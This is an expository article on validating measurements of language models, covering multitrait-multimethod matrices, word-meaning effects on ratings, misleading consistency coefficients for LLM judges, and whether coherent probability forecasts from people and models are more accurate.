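Thorndike inferred halo from correlations that seemed too high to be real, such as one of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that this inference relies on common sense about how high the correlation ought to be. Good qualities do sometimes go together, and brighter cadets may really have been fitter, so a high correlation between ratings proves neither halo nor tracking. The same difficulty arises with model judges, which often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance, according to Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*.

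### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to compare all the resulting correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They set four requirements:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially.
2. They should agree more than measures of different traits by different methods do.
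3. They should also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method do.
4. The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method one uses.

The first requirement concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. A test lacks discriminant validity if it correlates too highly with tests of something else.

To apply this to complexity and uncertainty, we need a method that does not depend on the model. Specialists could count the considerations that a full answer to each question must cover, and researchers could measure how much a panel of specialists disagrees about the answer. Suppose each outside measure has a weight of 0.8 on its own property and none on the cue, and the properties again correlate at 0.75. The two outside measures then correlate with each other at 0.48, as the model's two ratings do. The following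 table shows the other correlations for four models.

| Correlation between | Model tracks both properties | Model follows only the cue | Some of each | Both ratings follow uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's two ratings | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Complexity rating and outside complexity | 0.64 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Uncertainty rating and outside uncertainty | 0.64 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
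| Complexity rating and outside uncertainty | 0.48 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty rating and outside complexity | 0.48 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The top row is the same for every model, but the other rows differ. The first model meets all four requirements, and the second fails the first one. The third meets the first two, but its complexity rating agrees no better with the outside measure of complexity than with the model's own uncertainty rating. In the last column, a researcher who checked the complexity rating only against outside complexity would find a respectable correlation of 0.42. But the rating's correlation with outside uncertainty is higher, at 0.55, which shows that it measures the wrong thing.

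The differences would be easier to see if the two properties were less closely related. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits expected to be independent. They also warn that a matrix can show only that a measure differs from the measures of other traits in it, not from measures of every other trait.

### What the matrix revealed about human measures

When Campbell and Fiske arranged published data in this way, they often found that the method affected the correlations more than the trait did. In G. D. Mayo's study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, but objective measures of the two correlated at only 0.10. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that intelligent people try much harder. The ratings did contain some information, since rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with measured intelligence, and rated effort at 0.40 with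 measured effort. But rated intelligence also correlated at 0.46 with measured effort, so the raters had not clearly separated the two traits.

In another study, people's attitudes toward their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64 in interviews, as one would expect if people had a general attitude toward authority. On a checklist of descriptive traits, the same two attitudes correlated at 0.23. The interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss correlated at −0.10, which makes it doubtful that the interview measured that attitude at all.

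Even measurements that involve no human judgment can agree without being valid. In an experiment on rats, researchers measured hunger and thirst by how much the animals ran in an activity wheel. The hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with a repeat of the same measurement (0.83 and 0.92). The wheel apparently measured something like general activity much better than it distinguished hunger from thirst.

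Ratings of assertiveness came out better in a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with teammates' ratings. Only one of the 42 correlations between assertiveness in one set of ratings and a different trait in the other was higher. The raters seem to have recognized assertiveness itself, not just people they thought well of. But 0.46 was among the highest self-teammate correlations for the 22 traits, and several were close to zero.

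### What counts as a different method

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models in which the methods are a direct question, a paraphrase, a translation and a persona that the model adopts. Such a matrix can show how sensitive a model is to its prompt. But the same trained network answers under all four methods, so an association between "complex" and "uncertain" could affect the ratings under every method. Agreement across these methods is therefore closer to reliability than to validity.

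The same concern applies to a matrix built from two questionnaires that the same models answer, such as the one in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. A second language model would be a somewhat more independent method, and a count by specialists would be much more independent.

This approach is easier to apply to tests with answer keys. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls for both kinds of evidence from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. For example, there is little reason to regard mathematical skill as a separate capability unless the correlations distinguish it from other abilities.

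For model judges, researchers have often collected only half of this evidence. Chehbouni and colleagues note that early studies validated model judges mainly by correlating their scores with people's. This convergent evidence is only as good as the human scores, and it assumes that the models and people are rating the same thing. Three papers tested model judges of fluency on the same collection of summaries. In one, the models received the human raters' definition of fluency with irrelevant additions. In another they received a new definition, and in the third they received none.

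Noise can also make a matrix misleading. Random errors lower the correlation between two methods, but errors shared by two ratings from the same method keep their correlation high. An unreliable measure can therefore make the method's influence look larger than it is. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, measure each combination of trait and method with several items, correct for noise, and then test the requirements on the corrected correlations. They prefer this to the statistical model closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, because that model often fails to yield a usable solution, even for data simulated to fit it.

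Marsh and colleagues also stress that the line between trait and method depends on one's purpose. Someone who wants to know how many considerations a question involves treats technical vocabulary as a nuisance, but a teacher choosing questions for twelve-year-olds might count it as part of a question's complexity.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Outside measures are expensive, so it would be convenient to work out how good the ratings are from their correlations with each other. With three measures, there is a simple formula for this. Suppose a model also rates how much expertise each question requires, and that the three ratings correlate only because they all reflect one common factor. Call the correlation of a rating with that factor its loading, and write λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ for the three loadings. Then r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ and r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing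 by the third leaves λ₁², so

λ₁ = √(r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃).

If complexity correlates at 0.48 with uncertainty and at 0.40 with expertise, and uncertainty correlates at 0.30 with expertise, then complexity's loading is λ₁ = √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8. The loadings for uncertainty and expertise are 0.6 and 0.5, respectively.

The derivation assumes nothing about the common factor except that the three ratings share it, so it doesn't show that the complexity rating correlates at 0.8 with true complexity. If the ratings responded only to technical vocabulary, with weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, they would have exactly the same correlations with each other, and 0.8 would be the complexity rating's correlation with technical vocabulary.

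Three measures are also too few to test the assumption that there is only one common factor, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. With a fourth measure, the assumption can be tested by checking whether r₁₂r₃₄ equals r₁₃r₂₄, as it should if there is only one factor. Passing that test would support the assumption but would not identify the factor.

Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each given in a verbal and a pictorial form. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variation in scores came from a general factor common to all four tests, a little over 21% from whether the test was verbal or pictorial, and a little over 11% from whether it was mechanical or electrical. The general factor could be practical competence, perhaps from experience in workshops, but it could equally be motivation, or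 skill with multiple-choice questions and machine-read answer sheets. Campbell and Fiske call it uninterpretable without more varied methods and less related traits.

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a related method for sorting things into categories when nobody knows the right answers, such as when several doctors assess the same patients. The method starts with a guess about the right answers, estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. In its standard form, it assumes that raters err independently among items in the same true category, the same condition that made the witnesses' agreement count as evidence.

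Suppose three models label questions as "settled" or "open", half the questions are open, and every two models agree on 82% of them. If the models' errors are independent and each model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, 90% accuracy would explain this agreement, because two such models agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Now suppose instead that half the questions are technical, and that each model detects technical wording with 90% accuracy and labels technical questions as open. If their errors in detecting it are independent, the models will still agree on 82% of the questions. But if technical questions are no more likely to be open than others, each model's labels are right only half the time. Estimating accuracy from agreement would still give 90%, because it would count the models' shared errors as correct answers.

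### Ratings that follow the meanings of words

Raters' knowledge of what words mean might produce correlations even without a general impression or a shared cue in the questions. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade made a strong claim of this kind in the 1970s. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe the evidence, which came from seven studies. Observers recorded what people did at the time and later rated the same people from memory. For each pair of behaviors, the researchers had the correlation in the records, the correlation in the later ratings, and a rating of how similar the words for the two behaviors were in meaning.

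The correlations in the later ratings closely resembled the similarity scores, with an average correlation of 0.75. The correlations in the records were much less similar to both the similarity scores (0.26) and the later ratings (0.25). In one study of 30 boys at a summer camp, telling stories about one's own exploits and chatting with counselors more than necessary correlated at 0.05 in the records and 0.61 in the ratings.

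Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that people who rate others from memory fill the gaps by relying on similarities in meaning between words. If "talkative" seems close in meaning to "boastful", someone who remembers a boy as talkative will also rate him high for boasting. They did not deny that people differ in stable ways, but they held that observers had largely invented the organization of those differences into traits.

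Block, Weiss and Thorne replied in 1979 that counts of simple behaviors are a poor measure of complex psychological concepts. Romer and Revelle pointed out that observers in such studies usually assigned each act to a single category, so an act recorded as "advising" wasn't also recorded as "suggesting", even if it was both. This pushes the correlations in the records toward zero or below, even for behaviors that nearly always occur together. In one of Shweder and D'Andrade's own studies, advising and suggesting had a correlation of 0.00 in the records and 0.51 in the ratings.

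To test this explanation, Romer and Revelle gave eight graduate students 32 short descriptions of fictional people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose which of eight traits best fitted each description. The other four rated every description on all eight traits. Later, all the students rated the fictional people from memory. The following table shows how closely the patterns of correlations matched, on average.

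| Patterns compared | Students who chose one trait | Students who rated all eight |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments and memory ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| First judgments and word meanings | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory ratings and word meanings | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Among students who chose one trait, memory ratings seemed to depend on word meanings much more than first judgments did, but this difference disappeared among students who rated all eight. The experiment was very small, and the fictional people behaved much more consistently than real ones. It shows that the recording method can produce the pattern Shweder and D'Andrade found, but not that the method accounts for the whole pattern.

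The result also implies that words still influence ratings, but at the first judgment rather than in memory. Romer and Revelle consider this harmless, because someone who uses words correctly should give related ratings for related words. If one act is both advice and a suggestion, the two ratings should correlate. But that correlation is evidence only that the rater understands the words, since it would appear whether or not the rater had noticed who gave the most advice.

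Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, proposed that the effect depends on the kind of word, and that verbs for concrete behavior are not subject to it in the way that trait adjectives are. If something similar holds for language models, asking how many steps an answer requires would be safer than asking how complex the question is.

### Predicting survey results from the wording

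If word meanings produce the correlations between ratings, we should be able to predict those correlations before anyone gives a rating. For example, someone who agrees that "today is Monday" will agree that "tomorrow is Tuesday", and someone who likes working at a company will probably deny wanting to quit. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) tried to predict the correlations in workplace surveys, using two text-analysis programs to measure how similar the statements were in meaning. One learned from articles in American newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a dictionary-like database. Neither program used any information about the people who took the surveys.

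In the first study, 1,649 employees of a financial company rated their supervisors on a leadership questionnaire. Similarity of meaning accounted for 79% of the variation among the 990 correlations between pairs of statements. Two further studies, of 255 and 981 people, combined several questionnaires on leadership, motivation and results at work. In these, similarity of meaning accounted for 53% and 47% of the variation. Adding to the statistical model which scale each statement belonged to raised the three figures to between 68% and 87%.

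The text measures even reproduced a finding that normally looks causal. Employees with inspiring leaders reported working harder, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation, which suggests that leaders affect effort through motivation. The similarities in meaning among the statements about leadership, motivation and effort followed the same pattern.

The programs, however, could not reliably distinguish a statement from its negation, so they treated "it is raining" and "it is not raining" as nearly identical. For the leadership questionnaire, the researchers used theory to decide which correlations should be negative, and they were right about 255 of the 264 negative ones. Part of the 79% therefore comes from human knowledge of what the scales mean, although that knowledge was also available before anyone took the survey.

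In the fourth study, 5,332 students took a personality test, and similarity of meaning accounted for only 0.4% of the variation among 1,770 correlations. The test's designers had chosen statements that vary more freely in meaning. The students' answers still formed the usual five groups of traits, so the programs could not have predicted the agreement among answers from the words, though better programs might have predicted more of it.

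A later paper from the same line of research, *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, explains that the theory is about how answers relate to each other, not how high they are. We can't predict from the wording whether an employee will give a supervisor a 2 or a 5. But once we know the employee's rating on one statement, we may be able to use the wording to roughly predict the next. The ratings could contain real information about supervisors even though the correlations among them contain very little. The same may be true of a language model's ratings of questions. If the meanings of "complex" and "uncertain" already predict a correlation of 0.48, finding that correlation is weak evidence that the ratings track real properties, but it isn't evidence against tracking.

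Language models can also answer surveys in place of people, and their answers can't reflect real experience of a workplace. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires and compared how their answers grouped together with how people's do, using an index where 1 is a perfect match. On a questionnaire about work performance, the average was 0.83, compared with 0.37 by chance, and every model that gave a usable result did better than chance. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the average was higher, at 0.86, but that questionnaire's structure produces an average of 0.76 by chance, and ten of the 37 models did not clearly do better than chance.

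The models did worse at keeping different scales apart. The study divided the correlations between items from different scales by those between items from the same scale, and counted a ratio below 0.85 as adequate separation. On average, a model failed this test for 67% of the pairs of scales. The models' answers resembled human answers in how they fitted together, but the models distinguished less between related concepts, such as different aspects of engagement. A researcher who tested only whether items from the same scale went together would have missed this.

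### A consistency score that does not describe the judge

Researchers who have no outside measure often report a coefficient of internal consistency, which summarizes how well the items on a test agree with each other. The most common is Cronbach's alpha. For K items on a standardized scale with an average correlation of r, it equals

Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

Alpha does not depend on why the ratings correlate. Ten ratings that respond only to technical vocabulary, each with a weight of 0.55, correlate at about 0.30 and have an alpha of 0.81, which most researchers would consider good. Adding items also raises alpha. With an average correlation of 0.098, alpha is 0.52 for ten items and 0.81 for forty.

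Even so, *MindShift* (2025) includes alpha in its case that a clinical personality inventory is valid for language models. The study also tested whether prompts meant to raise or lower a trait changed the scores as intended, and for large models they did at least 95% of the time. This is better evidence than alpha because the researchers changed the prompts and observed the effect on the scores. But a model could pass this test by matching words in the prompt with words in the inventory.

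Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested how much can be learned about a model that grades answers from its internal consistency. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, with a checklist of ten claims for each question. Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Zhu replaced many of the missing claims with false or irrelevant sentences of similar length and topic, so that a judge could not succeed just by noticing that an answer covered the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each answer contained each claim, and 180 of its 210 responses were usable.

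The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve, although the answer did not mention any valve. Its verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.5223, measured by KR-20, a version of alpha for yes-or-no items. A judge that made no mistakes would have scored 0.5231, so a value of 0.52 was not evidence that the judge was mediocre.

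The near-match was partly luck. Zhu calculated that the coefficient would have averaged 0.470 if the judge had made errors at the same rates but independently of each other. The judge's actual errors clustered in certain questions and answers. When a judge wrongly accepts several claims in the same answer, those verdicts agree with each other, so the shared error counts as consistency in the coefficient. Here, the clustering raised the coefficient by about as much as the errors would otherwise have lowered it.

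The coefficient can depend far more on which answers the judge grades than on how well it grades them. Zhu ran simulations that fixed the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The average coefficient was 0.01 when all the answers were about equally good and 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. A judge with a 10% error rate had a coefficient of 0.451 on a moderately varied set, while one with a 20% error rate had 0.457 on a more varied set.

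The study used one judge, and its 180 usable answers came from only 13 questions, so it can't rule out a difference of 0.05 between the judge's coefficient and the error-free one. Reusing the same sentences across answers also made the task easier than ordinary grading. But the central argument doesn't depend on these details. Data from one judge and one prompt contain no variation between judges, so nothing computed from the verdicts alone can separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers.

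Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, where available, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a claim. Without correct verdicts, one can reword the grading instructions several times and measure how much the judge's verdicts change. This isolates one source of variation due to the judge, but it misses any error the judge repeats under every wording.

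## Do more coherent forecasters make better forecasts?

Forecasts are useful for testing whether coherence goes with accuracy. Probability theory specifies how the probabilities of related events must fit together, and the outcomes later provide a separate check on accuracy. Researchers can therefore measure the coherence of a set of forecasts before the outcomes are known and compare it with the forecasts' Brier scores afterward.

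### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

The forecaster who gave both major US parties a 60% chance of winning was exposed to a sure loss from bets at those odds. In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that extends this idea to any finite set of events. Someone's probabilities for the events are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all, if and only if no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees a profit.

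If all the probabilities come from one distribution, every bet has an average profit of zero under it, so no bet can win in every outcome. The other half of the theorem is more useful. If the forecasts contradict each other, some combination of bets wins in every outcome, however many forecasts there are and however hard the contradiction is to spot. A computer can search for the most profitable combination.

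Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of this profit as a measure of incoherence. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit.) Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is the largest value, over all stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of

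min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

In other words, the bettor spreads at most one unit over the bets so that the worst outcome is as profitable as possible.

In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. Suppose a ticket on each event pays $1 if the event happens and is priced at the model's probability. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of $0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for $0.2722. If the return lands in the combined range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise, nobody pays anything. The bettor keeps $0.0111 in both cases.

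The profit also shows how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. Since the correct probabilities are coherent, at least one of the three must be wrong by 0.0111 or more.

A profit of zero doesn't indicate how accurate a forecaster is. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The profit also depends on which events the forecaster is asked about, because adding events can raise it but never lower it.

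### Coherence and accuracy in people

Psychologists compared coherence and accuracy in people long before anyone tested language models. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that most of the early studies found only weak links. But *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) points out that a well-known group of these studies had too few participants to detect a modest correlation. The coherence scores in that group, unlike the accuracy scores, also let violations in opposite directions cancel out.

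Mellers and colleagues took the opposite approach and started with exceptionally accurate forecasters, the "superforecasters" who finished in the top 2% of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They gave them probability problems and compared them with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates. One problem concerned a disease that affects 1% of women of a certain age, and a test that is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The probability that a woman with a positive test has the disease is about 8%. Among superforecasters, 40% came within one percentage point of the right answer, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. When superforecasters got such problems wrong, their errors were generally about as large as other people's, so the groups differed mainly in how many people knew or applied the rule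 for solving them.

The groups also differed in other ways. Superforecasters worked in teams, while the regular forecasters in the study had worked alone and had no training in probability. Superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster, and Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy. But in one study of students that Mellers and colleagues cite, intelligence correlated at only 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence were the only link between accuracy and coherence, they would correlate at about 0.05 (0.17 × 0.28).

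Coherence is easiest to justify as a guide to forecasting skill when forecasters have no track record. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire for such cases in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. A track record is a better guide when one exists. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) report that past accuracy consistently predicts future accuracy better than any other factor.

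### Giving coherent people more weight

If coherent people tend to be more accurate, giving them more weight should improve group forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) began a line of research on this idea. Researchers usually ask each person for several logically related probabilities and find the nearest coherent set. Suppose someone gives four rival hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The nearest coherent set is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The distance between the two sets (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 0.10. The larger a person's distance, the less their corrected answers count in the group average.

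In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) improved on a simple average by up to 30% when they both corrected and weighted people's answers. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) found that weighting also significantly improved the accuracy of nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US election from about 16,000 people.

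Collins and colleagues separated the effect of weighting from that of correction by first making all the answers coherent, then comparing their weighted and unweighted averages. In one task, 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. In the other, 2,858 people received enough statistical information to calculate the right answers with Bayes' rule, and weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. Both figures come from the best of many combinations of group size and weighting method.

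These gains seem to have different explanations. In the statistical task, people find the right answer by applying the rules of probability, so coherence and accuracy are almost the same skill. In the general knowledge task, people who know that Armstrong was first will answer 1, 0 and 1 without thinking about probability, so their coherence is a by-product of their knowledge.

This suggests that coherence should be more informative when it is hard to achieve without knowing the answer, and the data support this. Weighting worked better when the researchers spread related statements across the session than when they presented them together. Someone who sees all the statements about the moon landing at once can easily make the numbers add up, but few people remember what they said about Armstrong after dozens of other questions. A person's coherence on a topic also predicted their accuracy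 on that topic much better than their coherence on the other 59 topics did. Coherence on the moon landing statements therefore mainly identified people who knew about the moon landing, rather than people with good judgment in general.

People can also be coherent without knowing anything. Four participants in the statistical task answered 50% to every question, which counted as coherent in that task. In large simulated groups, the strictest weighting sometimes gave these four a lot of weight, and the group's accuracy fell. Someone who is wrongly certain that Aldrin was the first person on the moon will also give perfectly coherent answers.

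An improvement in accuracy after answers are made coherent does not show that the original answers contained knowledge. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts how likely it was that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their total averaged 1.54 in one group and 1.77 in the other. Making them coherent reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, and then averaging across all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09. But when the researchers replaced the analysts' answers with random numbers, making those coherent reduced the error by 36%, from 0.33 to 0.21. Weighting analysts by coherence gave slightly less accurate results than weighting them equally.

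### From broken rules to Brier scores

Research on the coherence of language models' forecasts began with a concern about machines that outperform people. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, argue that even when nobody can tell whether such a machine's answers are right, we can still check whether they contradict each other. Their clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating the board makes no difference to who is winning. But in one position, rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by 69%, which shows that a program can be extremely strong overall and still be badly wrong about a particular position. Such failures were rare, and they became three to seven times rarer when the program searched eight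 times as many positions.

The same study tested two language models on questions about future events. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-3.5-turbo's were off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of cases and GPT-4's in 10.9%. The gap was smaller on the most complex check, which used Bayes' rule, where GPT-3.5-turbo had large violations in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.8%. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failure rate on opposites fell to 2.9%, but its failure rate on Bayes' rule rose to 68.6%. The events had not yet happened, so the researchers could not test whether more coherent forecasts were more accurate.

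Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions with known outcomes: 242 from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. They then built groups of related questions to test whether the forecasts followed ten rules of probability. To avoid overstating the relationship between coherence and accuracy, they left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

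The table shows how closely violations of each rule, measured by arbitrage profit, correlated with Brier scores. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The researchers calculated profit for a market whose prices change as people trade, so the figures are not comparable with Andrews and Sarkar's. The last column shows whether a forecaster could satisfy the rule by answering 50% to every question.

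| Rule | Platform questions | News questions | Always 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Reworded questions get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
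| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

Only one rule had a correlation above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. That rule concerns conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a candidate wins the election given that they win the nomination. The simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, had a fairly strong correlation on the platform questions and a negative one on the news questions.

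Any single correlation is weak evidence. The researchers also used a second measure of incoherence, so there are 40 correlations for individual rules, and we would expect the highest of them to be partly luck. For the law of total probability on the platform questions, the correlation was 0.20 with the first measure and 0.77 with the second. With only about 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.85, even if we treat closely related models as independent.

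The last column may explain part of the pattern. On the news questions, the three rules that a constant 50% forecast breaks had the three highest correlations. A model that stays close to 50% when it doesn't know the answer will do fairly well on the other seven rules, so passing them is weaker evidence of knowledge. The platform questions fit this explanation less well, because one of those three rules had a correlation of only 0.20 on them.

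Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them more coherent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates related ones, asks a model for all the probabilities, and replaces them with the coherent set that a bettor would use to make the largest guaranteed profit. For example, if a model gives an event 50% under one wording and 60% under another, the program returns about 55%. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini, repeating the procedure on its own output up to four times. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules that the program used, but not reliably on other rules. Their accuracy did not reliably improve either, even though coherence and accuracy were correlated across models.

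### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models on questions whose logical relationships were all known. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date, they showed each model the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days without naming the company. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked for the probability of each event in a separate session.

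Average arbitrage profit, the measure of coherence, varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

Moderate errors in a model's probabilities barely affect its Brier score, because the score squares errors and mostly reflects the randomness of the events. These results therefore don't mean that the models differed a hundred times more in coherence than in knowledge. If the best model's probabilities were exactly right, adding random errors of about 14 percentage points to each would produce the worst model's score. Errors of that size in separate answers would also make the answers incoherent. The correlation could therefore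 come largely from some models having more random error in their probabilities than others.

The next day's returns were also largely unpredictable. If returns followed a bell curve with a steady spread, a forecaster who gave each event its long-run frequency would have a Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The task mostly tested whether a model could turn 60 past returns into sensible frequencies. That is closer to the statistical task that Collins and colleagues used, where coherence and accuracy take almost the same skill, than to recalling who first walked on the moon.

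Memorization is another possible explanation. Several of the models were trained on text that may have covered the dates in the study, and a model that had memorized how a stock moved would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. Memorization can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, since OpenAI released it before the first of those dates.

Further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B showed that coherence depends on how the questions are asked. When the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. A model that sees all the events together can make the numbers add up without knowing more about the stock, just as people can. Incoherence rose when the person asking mentioned something irrelevant, such as that their phone battery was at 70%, so the model's probabilities evidently depended on more than the stock's history. Random variation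 between answers was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions.

### When the repairer knows the answer

Many forecasts that don't make sense together break no logical rule. Suppose a forecaster says there is an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. This implies that if Russia does invade another European country, it will very likely invade Austria. The example comes from *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 report by FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasting. FutureSearch had a language model review sets of forecasts for such tensions and change the probabilities to remove them. It measured inconsistency by how far the model moved the average forecast.

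The company tested nine agents, models that search for and read information over many steps, on 1,430 questions. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could only use a copy of the web from before the events. The most consistent agent used Claude Opus 5, and the reviewer moved its forecasts by an average of 0.96 percentage points. The least consistent used Claude Sonnet 5, and the reviewer moved its forecasts by an average of 2.04 points. These were also the most and least accurate agents, respectively. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Consistency clearly separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

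The repaired forecasts had better Brier scores for all nine agents, although the improvement was statistically significant for only four. The gains ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0031. These are small, but the second- to fifth-best agents were within 0.004 of each other before the repair. The agents whose forecasts the reviewer changed most tended to improve most.

FutureSearch argues that it is hard to be consistent and wrong if each forecast is reasonable on its own, because the errors would have to be coordinated. It acknowledges that an agent could be perfectly consistent and useless by answering 50% to everything, but notes that leading agents don't do this. However, a single mistaken assumption can easily produce coordinated errors. An agent that overestimates how often countries go to war will give reasonable-looking probabilities that are too high for every possible invasion, and those probabilities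 may be very consistent with each other.

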